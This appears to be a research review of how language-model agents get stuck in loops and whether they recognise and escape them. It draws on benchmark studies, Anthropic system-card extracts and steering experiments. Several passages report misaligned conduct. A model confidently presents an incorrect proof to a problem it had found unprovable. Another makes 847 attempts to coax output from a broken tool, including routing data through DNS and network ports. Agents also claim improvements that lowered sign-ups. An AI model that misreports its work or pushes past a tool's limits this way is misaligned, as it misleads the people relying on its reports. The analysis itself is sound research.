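In the Wikipedia game that Ziomek and colleagues used, an agent has 30 clicks to reach the target page. Each prompt gives the list of pages the agent has visited, the titles of the current and target pages, and up to 50 links, but not the text of any article. The shortest route takes 3 or 4 clicks in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium games and 7 or 8 in hard ones.

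The researchers report three measures of looping:

- *Loop frequency* is the share of games in which the agent visits any page more than once.
- *Recovery rate* is the share of those games in which the agent still reaches the target.
- *Maximum visits* is how often the agent visited its most-visited page, averaged over games.

For example, an agent that revisits a page in 20 of 100 games, and reaches the target in 5 of those 20, has a loop frequency of 20% and a recovery rate of 25%. This definition of a loop is very broad. It counts a player who reaches a dead end, goes back to "France" and tries a different link, although going back was probably the right move.

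| Model | Difficulty | Loop frequency | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | Medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Medium | 73% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard | 92% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | 86% | 10% |

No model recovered more often on hard games than the two in the table. (The paper's main text gives 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only the appendix's 12% fits the model's overall success rate of 18%.) Some of these percentages are based on few games; Gemini 3 Pro's 62%, for instance, is about 16 of 26 games. On hard games, maximum visits averaged 7.1 for GPT-5 Nano and 6.2 for Kimi K2. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.1, won 29% of hard games, up from 23% for Gemini 3. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the best may now do better.

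Across models, each extra percentage point of loop frequency was associated with a success rate about one point lower. Ziomek and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models fail to replan, but much of the correlation follows from the rules of the game. A game ends as soon as the agent reaches the target, so every failed game lasts the full 30 clicks and gives the agent more time to revisit a page. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of hard games and won 10% of those. It won all the hard games in which it did not loop, which brought its overall success rate to about 23%. Every hard game it lost therefore contained a loop, whatever caused the loss.

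### What counts as loop awareness

Ziomek and colleagues use two kinds of evidence for what they call loop awareness. In their appendix, they treat a high recovery rate as a sign of awareness and a high number of visits as a sign of "blind" looping. They also read the written reasoning from 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them wins and half losses. About two-thirds of these games contained loops, and in nearly all of those the model acknowledged that it was repeating itself, though it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages. A high number of visits is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware of its loop, since it may have noticed the loop without finding a better move.

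In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram", a page about a type of photograph, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors. On the "Parthenon" page, it chose "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15, for much the same reasons. Back on that page at step 26, it wrote that repeated visits to Athens had led to loops, chose "Ephesus" instead and went on to win. This is good evidence that it recognised the loop, because it faced the same page with a longer history and made a new choice for a reason that fitted that history. However, it wrote that "the user" had been stuck, although the prompt says "you have visited", so it apparently didn't recognise that it was the one repeating itself.

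Another game ended at Rojhuwas, a village in India. Gemini 3 spent most of steps 8 to 30 alternating between the pages for two nearby towns, Bawal and Rewari. On each page it gave a sensible reason for going to the other. At step 14 it wrote that it would reassess, then chose Bawal again.

Claude Opus 4.5 played the same game and got stuck on "Beri", a page with only two links, one to itself and one to "Berry", the fruit. At step 18 it noted that the history showed three visits, wrote "This seems like a loop" and clicked "Beri" again. One step later it chose "Berry" and said it did so because "Beri" had kept it in a loop. If that was its real reason, the model had recognised the loop and escaped it. But it never reached Rojhuwas, so the game counts as a failure to recover.

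### The loop ratio

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from their recorded steps, uses a stricter definition. A *cycle* is a series of steps that starts and ends in the same state and contains no shorter cycle. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A cycle counts as a loop only if it comes immediately after an identical one, with the same states and actions. The *loop ratio* is the number of actions in loops divided by the total number of actions.

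Suppose a shopping agent starts on a page of search results and takes ten actions:

| Step | Action | Effect | Part of a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the red lamp | Results → red lamp | No |
| 2 | Go back | Red lamp → results | No |
| 3 | Open the red lamp | Results → red lamp | Yes |
| 4 | Go back | Red lamp → results | Yes |
| 5 | Open the next page | Results → page 2 | No |
| 6 | Click "Filter" | None | No |
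| 7 | Click "Filter" | None | Yes |
| 8 | Click "Filter" | None | Yes |
| 9 | Open the blue lamp | Page 2 → blue lamp | No |
| 10 | Buy it | Blue lamp → receipt | No |

Four of the ten actions belong to repeated cycles, so the loop ratio is 40%. The measure doesn't count the first visit to the red lamp or the first click on "Filter", which is reasonable because the agent had to try them to learn anything. However, it misses some obvious loops. An agent could open the red lamp, go back, open the blue lamp, go back, and repeat this forever. Its loop ratio would be zero because each visit to a lamp is a separate cycle and no two consecutive cycles are the same.

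*TIDE* reports loop ratios for 17 models in five environments. In FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes, the ratio was 63.3% for Mistral-7B and 32.0% for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Larger models usually looped less, but the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a ratio of 37.7% in FrozenLake. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five environments.

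Ratios this low could mean that a model notices a failed cycle and tries something else, or that it seldom gets stuck. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result in BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task, where both models solved every problem. When models did loop, they tended to be more certain of their actions than at other times, as reasoning models are during loops in text.

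Agents that operated phones and computers also looped. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for such tasks, had a loop ratio of 44.8% on Android tasks. On a set of desktop tasks, clicks made up about half of the looping actions for four of the five agents examined. *TIDE* suggests that agents have trouble locating buttons on the screen. An agent that keeps missing a button may notice that nothing has happened but not know what to change.

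### Repeated calls in government tests

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests run jointly by government bodies from several countries, including Singapore and the United Kingdom. In one part, two unnamed models attempted hacking challenges from two collections, Intercode and the harder Cybench. The researchers counted a *repetitive action* when an agent made the same tool call, with identical arguments, at least three times in a row. They counted *stagnant reasoning* when more than 75% of the distinct words used across two consecutive pieces of reasoning appeared in both.

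| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with repetitive actions | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed Cybench runs that reached the token limit | 81% | 19% |
| Success on Intercode | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Success on Cybench | 10.5% | 8.2% |

Model E looped far more but also solved more challenges, so one cannot rank models' abilities by how much they repeat themselves. Model F tended to stop early by using a tool for giving up, often after repeating itself for a while. It may have stopped because the challenge looked too hard rather than because it recognised that it was looping.

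Both counts include some repetition that may have been harmless. Seah and colleagues' example of a repetitive action is an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times, which is what a player should do to walk three squares north. The agent that kept announcing it was giving up complained that the system did not respond to its tool calls, so it may have had no working way to stop.

### Escaping because of false information

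Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied a robot that tries to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part can move only when certain others are in the right position. OpenAI's o1 model chose the robot's moves and had to work out these dependencies by trial and error within 20 steps. It opened the box in 80% of trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of every part. It reached that rate within 11 steps with images but needed 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the results of about a fifth of its moves from the images.

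The researchers suspected that the mistakes were helping. They built a simulation that gave another model, GPT-4o, text descriptions and, with a set probability, reported the opposite of what a move had done. With no false reports, the model succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of reports were false, it succeeded in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials without false reports, and this share was about a quarter lower when 40% of reports were false.

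One plausible explanation is that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the model receives the same description again and tends to respond the same way. A false report gives it new input. If so, the model escapes the loop because it has less accurate information about what it has done, which is nearly the opposite of recognising the loop.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Zenkri and Brock define a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in a trial. With only four parts, a player who moved them at random for 20 steps would produce such a repeat in about three-quarters of trials. Success also ends a trial early, which leaves less time for repeats, so the fall in loops could partly result from the higher success rate rather than cause it. The researchers present this only as a candidate explanation and note that both models are out of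 date.

### Recovering with no sign of recognition

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked separately at whether agents showed signs of recognising their errors and whether they recovered from them. They collected 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models and three researchers identified 1,403 errors in these runs. Agents recovered from 725 of these errors without outside help. In 553 of the recoveries, the agent acknowledged the error or did something clearly aimed at correcting it. In the other 172, nearly a quarter of the recoveries, there was no identifiable point at which the agent recognised the error.

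These errors were of many kinds, but the researchers use a loop to show how this can happen. An agent has found that one product is too expensive and that another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between their pages. Eventually it chooses the right product and moves on. Its reasoning about the task ended the loop, and nothing it wrote or did suggests that it noticed the pointless switching.

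Even in the other 553 cases, the agent may have noticed only a mistake in the task, such as an address typed in the wrong box, and not a pattern in its own behaviour.

Where recognition was observable, agents usually recognised an error about one step after it occurred. The time from recognition to recovery varied more, although agents fixed 73.3% of recognised errors in the desktop tasks within two further steps. The longest recovery took 78 steps in all. Similarly, models in the Wikipedia games often wrote that they were looping and then kept looping. The timings cover only errors from which agents recovered, so they don't measure how long agents can go without noticing an error.

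### Mistaking stagnation for progress

An agent can also be stuck while each of its actions is new and seems useful. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase the number of people who signed up. Simulated visitors responded to features such as the length of the text and the number of steps in the form. The agent made one change per cycle, and the researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep it:

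- accept the change whenever the agent claimed that it was an improvement
- ask a stronger model, which read the files, the change and its own past verdicts but didn't see the number of sign-ups
- accept the change only if sign-ups actually increased

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes left sign-ups the same or reduced them. In one run that relied on the agent's claims, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included adding a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91, but the agent described each as an improvement.

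The stronger model was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It did much better on a second task, where it accepted no useless changes. Success there meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as including an email box. Its mistakes on the first task were evidently due more to missing information than to poor judgement. But when the researchers relied on the agent's own claims on the second task, half of the accepted changes achieved nothing, even though the agent could have checked the requirements.

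The agent made its claims before anyone measured the results, so they were partly forecasts. This makes them more direct evidence of overconfidence than of a failure to notice past stagnation. The study was also a small pilot, with one agent model and three runs per method, and the simulated visitors' preferences affect the size of the errors.

Park and Choi had the idea for the experiment after observing an agent that worked on a real web service for six weeks. It judged its own progress by whether each cycle had produced a new analysis, and it approved all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while measures such as sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or didn't change. At some point this agent, too, recognised that it was stagnating but carried on, because that insight could itself count as a new analysis. After the researchers made approval depend on real results, the agent switched from writing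 analyses to releasing changes. These observations come from only one case.

### When the history is in the prompt

The prompt in the Wikipedia game lists the visited pages, so an agent can infer that it is looping without any privileged access, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it counted its visits to "Beri". A failure to escape a loop is more informative here than in most tests, because the agent cannot have lost the record of where it had been. But the prompt does not include the model's earlier reasoning, which may be why Gemini 3 could make the same argument for Athens twice.

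The list also makes it harder to interpret an escape from a loop. It grows with every click, and this small change in the prompt may lead to a different choice even if the model has not detected any repetition. One could test this by removing the list. If the agent escapes just as often, it was probably not relying on the list.

*TIDE* compared agents with and without a history of their past steps. It measured the effect on performance, using a score that rewards solving more tasks and solving them sooner, but not the effect on loops. In simulated household tasks, where the agent has to remember what it has seen, removing the history reduced most models' scores to zero. In FrozenLake, where the current grid contains everything the agent needs, the history made little difference to most models. However, Phi-4-reasoning did considerably worse with the history, scoring 48.8 with it and 70.7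 without it, so an agent that has a record of its past steps will not necessarily use it well.

### How difficulty distorts recovery rates

Gemini 3 Pro's recovery rate fell from 62% on easy games to 10% on hard ones. Ziomek and colleagues describe this as a loss of the ability to adapt, but the model may have noticed its loops just as often and then faced a harder task. Finishing the task is a much stricter test than leaving the loop, because an agent that leaves a loop at step 26 with the target still eight clicks away cannot win however well it plays.

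Recovery rates are also hard to compare between agents, because agents loop in different games. Suppose agents A and B both loop in the same 10 hard games and recover in 2 of them. B also loops in 20 easy games and recovers in 16, while A wins those games without looping. A's recovery rate is 20% and B's is 60% (18 out of 30), so B appears three times as good at recovering only because it also loops in easy games.

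Duan, Jia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing three models on tasks where all three had made errors:

| Model | Errors recovered, all desktop tasks | Errors recovered, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its lead over the older Claude model, but Kimi K2.5 lost much of its advantage. One model's errors may be easier to fix than another's, even on the same task.

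Some tests restart an agent from the middle of a task and rank its possible next actions by how well they work. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that such rankings can hide how rarely an agent recovers. If two actions use the same resources and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, repeated tests will pick the better one exactly as reliably as if they succeeded 20% and 10% of the time. When every action fails, the results look perfectly consistent because all the actions tie at zero.

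A task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. In the government tests, repetition was much more common on hard challenges, but an automated review of the transcripts found problems with internet access in almost all of those challenges. An agent that kept retrying a connection may have been dealing with a broken test.

Missing knowledge can have a similar effect. In another Wikipedia game, Claude Opus 4.5 was looking for Sječevac, a Croatian village that it had placed in Serbia. It spent most of the first 14 steps moving between Serbian towns, then happened to reach the page for Croatia. There it noted the towns it had already visited, but clicked on Serbia again. Recognising the loop would have helped only if it had led the model to reconsider where the village was.

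## Observations of stuck models in training and testing

Developers can observe many more loops than outside researchers can, because training a model produces a huge number of transcripts. Anthropic publishes extracts from some of these transcripts in its system cards, which report how a new Claude model behaved in training and tests. In several extracts, a model describes its own loop accurately and then continues it.

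### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an extract from training in which the model calculates the area of a triangle. It reached the equation −½S = −12, where S is the area, so the right answer was 24. The model wrote 48, corrected itself to 24, and then gave 48 as its final answer. It remarked, "I keep writing 48 by accident", did it again and complained in capitals. Later it wrote that a demon had possessed it, and that it would type 48 in its response because its fingers were possessed. The response worked out 24 correctly but gave 48 as the answer.

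Anthropic calls this *answer thrashing*. The sentence "I keep writing 48" is a true statement about the model's own behaviour rather than about triangles. The model also predicted its final mistake. Its comments seem to have affected what it did next, since it apologised, tried again and at one point decided to accept the wrong answer. This comes close to recognition, although anyone reading the transcript could have seen the same pattern and made the same prediction. Patients with frontal lobe damage who call a match wrong and then repeat it show a similar gap between knowing and doing.

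The model was much worse at explaining its behaviour than at describing it. It attributed the behaviour first to an accident and then to a demon (presumably as a joke). Like Maier's participants with the two cords, it did not mention the likely cause.

### Where the wrong answer came from

Anthropic at first attributed thrashing to wrong labels. In this kind of training, software compares the model's answer with a stored one and gives a higher reward if they match. The stored answer to the triangle problem was 48, which was wrong. Rewarding it made the model more likely to answer 48, but the model could still solve a simple equation, so the answer it remembered differed from the one it calculated.

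Two analyses of the model's hidden states support this explanation. The first used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. The graph traced the answer "48" to a feature that promotes saying 48 and was already active in the problem statement. The second used an activation oracle, a model that describes hidden states in words. Its description of one token in the problem included "the standard answer is 48". So the model apparently represented the wrong answer before it had calculated anything.

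Wrong labels cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, describes thrashing over variable names in code, which are not answers. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing, much as people in January write last year's date, cross it out and write it again. Each failure also leaves another copy of the wrong word in the model's context, which may make the next failure more likely, as in other loops of repeated text. This broader explanation has less support than the original one because it rests mainly on where thrashing occurs, and the attribution graph covered only the triangle problem.

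Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. This was around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed its task or gave the right response, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items.

Models usually recover, but this is weak evidence that noticing the problem helped, because chance could explain the recovery, as it could for the wasps. If a model writes the wrong word in 80% of its attempts, whether or not it has noticed the problem, it still has about an 89% chance of writing the right word at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic's figures do not show whether the chance of success rises after the model comments on the problem.

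### Changing its mind

In a related behaviour, the model can write either answer but cannot settle on one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a programming task in which the model had to decide whether its code should cover two types of host name or also a third, ".local". It chose two and wrote "FINAL", then changed its mind. It later chose all three, "for real", and promised to make no more changes. It also wrote that it would stop second-guessing, but reopened the question almost immediately. The extract ends with the model choosing the original two and writing, "FINAL. No more changes."

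The model labelled its decision "FINAL" four times in this extract, in much the same words each time. It kept reconsidering after the first three, so the words can hardly explain why it stopped after the fourth. A reader who saw only the ending might think that the model had recognised its indecision and put a stop to it, because nothing comes after the last resolution to show that it failed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model had found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It changed its answer 30 times before committing to one. While switching, it put the choice at 50-50, or perhaps 55-45 "depending on my mood". This estimate described the stalemate fairly and was a good reason to pick one answer and mention the other, but the model kept switching.

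Anthropic measures this behaviour by counting *reversals*, in which a model commits to an answer and then changes it. Ten or more reversals in one response count as sustained uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, distinguishes such uncertainty from outbursts of frustration. The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, continues the comparison.

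| Model | Sustained uncertainty in training | Strong expressions of distress in training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Above 10% early on, then falling | Less frequent than in Opus 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Not elevated | Peaked at 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Never above 4% | Peaked at 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Lowest of the models measured | About as low as in any model measured |

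These rates do not update the 0.01% figure for thrashing, in which a model cannot decide between two answers, because they measure cases where the model has decided but writes the wrong word. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the part of the next version's system card that covers such behaviour. That version was released in November, and he gives a general impression of it rather than a rate.

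Sustained uncertainty became less common as Opus 4.8's training went on. Anthropic believes the model really became less uncertain, because nothing in training penalised it for expressing uncertainty. Rewards for finished tasks may still have indirectly discouraged long hesitation. In either case, a model can learn to settle on an answer sooner without learning to recognise when it is stuck in a loop.

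### An inequality that could not be proved

Anthropic describes how Mythos Preview got stuck trying to prove an algebraic inequality that was unprovable. The model soon identified that the problem left out necessary information, but attempted a proof anyway. After repeated failures, it wrote "I'm stuck" several times and claimed to give up, but kept going. It then set the free variables to zero, which reduced the problem to a trivial special case. It went back over this approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof.

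The model had found the most useful fact near the start. It could have replied that the problem was underspecified, and nothing in the next 56 rounds produced a better answer. Its statement that it was stuck was accurate but had little visible effect on its plan.

It is harder to say whether continuing was a mistake from the model's position. If earlier training had rewarded proofs and given nothing for an honest refusal, even a poor attempt might have offered a better chance of reward. In arithmetic experiments by Guan and colleagues, a model learned to decline problems it could not solve once declining scored better than a wrong answer. A model may therefore recognise that it is making no progress and still continue because it has learned that stopping earns less reward.

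### A tool that returned nothing

In another case, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview a simple question that required a command-line tool, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get a result. It tried putting the output into file names, opening network ports and sending information through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. It left comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". Towards the end, it drafted and redrafted an apology for being unable to answer.

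A detector that looked for identical commands could have missed much of this, because the model kept trying new methods. The first few were sensible, since a tool that prints nothing might still be able to write a file. But each failure weakens the case for another attempt. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how quickly. If we know nothing in advance and treat all attempts alike, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). This is about 7% after 12 failures, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 847. The true chances were probably even lower, because the model likely tried its most promising ideas first.

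The model's comments mentioned the mounting failures long before it stopped. It ended the loop with an apology, but it is unclear what prompted this. The model may have concluded that the tool was beyond repair, run out of ideas, or approached a limit on its output.

### Emotion-related activations

Anthropic also recorded the models' hidden states in these cases and analysed them using *emotion vectors*, which are directions in the hidden states that correspond to concepts such as "desperate" or "calm". A vector's activation measures how strongly the hidden state at a given token points in that direction. These activations measure how the model represents a concept and do not establish that it felt anything.

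Anthropic found that activation of the "desperate" vector rose steadily during the attempts at the inequality and stayed high while the model wrote that it was giving up but continued. It dropped when the model settled on the trivial approach, then rose sharply when the model briefly expressed doubt that this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented its incorrect proof. With the broken tool, "frustrated" peaked during the first dozen or so failures, while "desperate" rose gradually and then fluctuated.

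Thrashing showed a similar pattern. Averaged over 40 examples, "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction.

These signals do not seem to detect loops themselves. In thrashing, they changed at the first mistake, before the model had repeated anything. In the inequality case, "desperate" fell just as the model began the approach it would go over 56 times, and rose again only when the model doubted that approach. The signal seems to follow how well the work appears to be going, which can differ greatly from how well it is actually going. A model that relied on it would be more likely to abandon a difficult but promising method than a useless one that seemed nearly finished.

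The words in the transcript may also produce some of the activation. Anthropic reports evidence that emotion vectors influence behaviour, but warns that they also respond to the surface meaning of the text, so a "desperate" vector might well become active after the model has written "This is getting desperate". The words can't explain all of it, because in Opus 4.6 Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Timing could help to show whether the words cause the activation, but the published curves for the inequality and the broken tool are averages over 500 and 2,000 tokens, too coarse to show whether a change came just before or just after a particular sentence. As with the probes that detect loops in written reasoning, a signal that researchers can read may have no effect on whether the model stops.

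### Conversations that could not end

Two models can also keep each other in a loop. For each of several models, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model, with an opening instruction that it could act freely. Of the conversations between copies of Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

In one example, the copies had written a sonnet together and were saying goodbye. One said it would send no more echoes and would let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and agreed to let that be the last word, but the next message was a picture of a turtle, a reference to the sonnet.

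Other models got stuck in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and the older Opus 4.1 ended 32% with long sequences of celebratory symbols and affirmations. All of these models failed to leave their loops, but only Mythos Preview often talked about the loop it was in, so models that get stuck differ in their ability or inclination to comment on it.

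Mythos Preview may have had no way to end the conversation. The experiment lasted a set number of turns, and a copy that had decided to say nothing still had to respond to the next message. If so, it was right when it said it couldn't end the conversation, and staying in the loop didn't mean it had failed to recognise the loop or control its own behaviour. Some earlier models came closer to silence by exchanging blank messages. A further test could give each copy a command that ends the conversation and count how many use it.

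With human users, Mythos Preview has almost the opposite habit. It tends to wind conversations down before the user expects. When one user pointed this out, the model wrote, "I don't actually know how to not do it", and then stopped mid-sentence. Asked whether something had cut it off, it replied that the ending was deliberate. It started to explain why, then noted that explaining the joke was another way of closing the conversation. After the user's prompt, it could describe the habit and interrupt it once, but it fell back into it in its next reply.

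### Models that end their own loops

There are few well-documented cases of a model ending its own loop because it recognised that it was in one. When a model does recover from thrashing, the cause is usually unknown. Opus 5 ended its indecision after 30 reversals, and Mythos Preview gave up on the broken tool. Both eventually did something reasonable, but so late that their earlier comments can't have been enough to make them stop.

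The most encouraging reports come from people who tested Mythos Preview on software projects. According to Anthropic, earlier models would acknowledge a faulty pattern and then immediately repeat it. Testers with long experience of those models said Mythos Preview was the first they had seen follow through, by working out why an assumption was wrong and what to change. In one case, a helper agent it had started returned incorrect information, and Mythos Preview found and corrected the cause of the mistake instead of just trying again.

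We would expect this behaviour from a system that recognises its loops. However, the testers knew which model they were using, and they reported impressions rather than measuring how often it escaped loops. In the example, the helper made the error, so the model did not have to notice a pattern in its own work. The improvement also did not extend to every task. When engineers used the model to investigate faults in running computer systems, it often mistook correlation for causation and stuck with its explanation when others were possible. One copy said it was somewhat better at noticing its own flaws than at not having them.

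### How far selected transcripts can go

The triangle problem transcript is enough to show that a model can accurately describe its loop without escaping it. The published cases can't show how often models that describe a loop also escape it, because Anthropic chose many of them for the distress the model expressed. A model that notices a loop on the second round and quietly changes course would make a much less striking example.

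Commenting on a loop would predict escape if models left 90% of the loops they commented on and 50% of the others, but not if they left 90% of both. A selection of long, unhappy transcripts could look the same in either case, because it would draw mostly on loops that models failed to leave. Even a real difference in escape rates would not show that commenting helped, since models might comment more often on loops that are easier to escape.

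The broken tool and the unprovable inequality are also unusual causes of trouble, at least for newer models. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks accounted for only about 1% of the distress that Mythos 5.1 expressed in training. The rest occurred on tasks that were difficult or whose answers were hard to check. It is less obvious when to stop on those tasks, because another attempt might succeed.

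The comments may also be scripted responses learned from human accounts of being stuck. They can still be true, because people tend to write such things when they are stuck. But a model could learn when to write "I'm stuck" without learning to take being stuck into account when deciding what to do.

Anthropic found some direct evidence that training data shapes how Mythos Preview describes itself. It used influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output, to study the model's frequent statements of uncertainty about its own experience. The analysis often traced these statements to training data about the model's character, especially data on that uncertainty. The sources were varied enough to suggest that the model was not just repeating a memorised script. Anthropic did not report the same analysis for statements about being stuck, so it is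 unknown how much human examples shaped them.

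## Experiments that alter a model's internal states

Recordings like those of Mythos Preview's "desperate" vector can't show whether an internal state affects what the model does. Researchers can test this by changing the state themselves and keeping everything else the same. If the model's behaviour or report then changes, that behaviour or report depends on the state.

The usual method is *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden states. To find a direction for "bread", researchers record the hidden states while the model processes "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. For example, if hidden states contained only two numbers, and the state was (5, 1) for bread and (2, 1) on average for other words, the bread direction would be (3, 0). Adding it at strength 2 would turn a state of (1, 4) into (7, 4). Researchers can also *ablate* a feature, which means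 removing its contribution, or *patch* a run, which means replacing part of its hidden states with the same part from another run.

None of the following experiments put a model in a loop. The closest is a study of recovery from steering, which tests whether a model changes course by itself when its answer has gone wrong. The others test whether models can report or predict what happens inside them, so they concern self-monitoring in general.

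### Getting back on topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five open models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. While a model answered, they steered it at every token towards an unrelated topic, such as cooking terms. They took the steering directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, some of which people can interpret. For each feature, they looked for the steering strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

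In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards positions of the human body. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began a reasonable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

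A judge model counted a restart only if the answer contained an explicit phrase such as "Wait, that's not right". Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The other four models, which were smaller, did so in less than 1%. These figures exclude answers in which a model drifted back to the question without saying so.

Without steering, the models did not restart once in 7,892 answers, so the restarts were not just a habit of style. But steering both alters the hidden states and fills the context with off-topic text that the model can read like any other text.

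To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text. With steering on, it restarted in 2–3% of answers to the same questions. That rate is below the overall 7.4% because the test used only answers with long off-topic passages, which excluded those with an early restart. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones.

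Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to cause a restart, and the altered hidden states seem to have hindered restarting. Recognition is still possible, since it can come from rereading one's own work. But the model may simply have responded to a passage that didn't fit the question, without representing anything about its own behaviour. It also continued without an explicit restart in at least 86% of cases, although the text was plainly off topic.

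### After the restart

Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues to push the model away. One possibility is that the first few on-topic sentences help to keep the rest on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries by Llama-3.3-70B, scoring the steered text in three conditions:

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No on-topic text to start from | 8.7 |
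| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the model's own text after the restart, raised the score by 21.8 points. The model's own restart raised it by 45.8, so on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the words of the correction are a stronger cue than an ordinary passage, or because an internal process counteracts the steering. A less interesting possibility is that it reflects how the cases were selected. If all 447 were successful recoveries, as the researchers' term for them implies, then the model's own text had been selected for quality and the continuations in the second condition had not.

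The researchers also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They compared the model's activity on answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one, and found 26 features that differed. Ablating all 26 reduced the restart rate by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Ablating random features with similar activity raised the rate slightly, to 7.9%, so the drop was not a general effect of damaging the model.

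These 26 features do not cleanly detect off-topic text, since about half were equally or less active when the text was off topic. Some have labels such as "hesitation and uncertainty markers", so removing them may partly have made it harder for the model to write the phrases that the judge counted. Three-quarters of the restarts remained after ablation. On 20 new questions, ablation reduced successful recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is a drop from only about 12 answers to 9.

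The timing of the features' activity doesn't answer the question either. The features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers without a restart, and their activity began to change before the model wrote its correction. But the off-topic text was already in the context by then.

### More restarts without better ones

An instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect than ablation. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the instruction made restarts more frequent but no more likely to succeed.

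McKenzie and colleagues used another model to write examples in which an answer drifts off topic and then corrects itself. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts before the writer apologises and starts again. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the corrections but not on the mistakes. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that succeeded did not rise.

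The model had apparently learned to behave like someone who notices a mistake, without getting better at fixing mistakes. As with trained reflection phrases, counting the phrases alone would have suggested that self-monitoring had improved. But the researchers tried only one training method and did not steer the model during training. A model that practised recovering from real disturbances might learn more.

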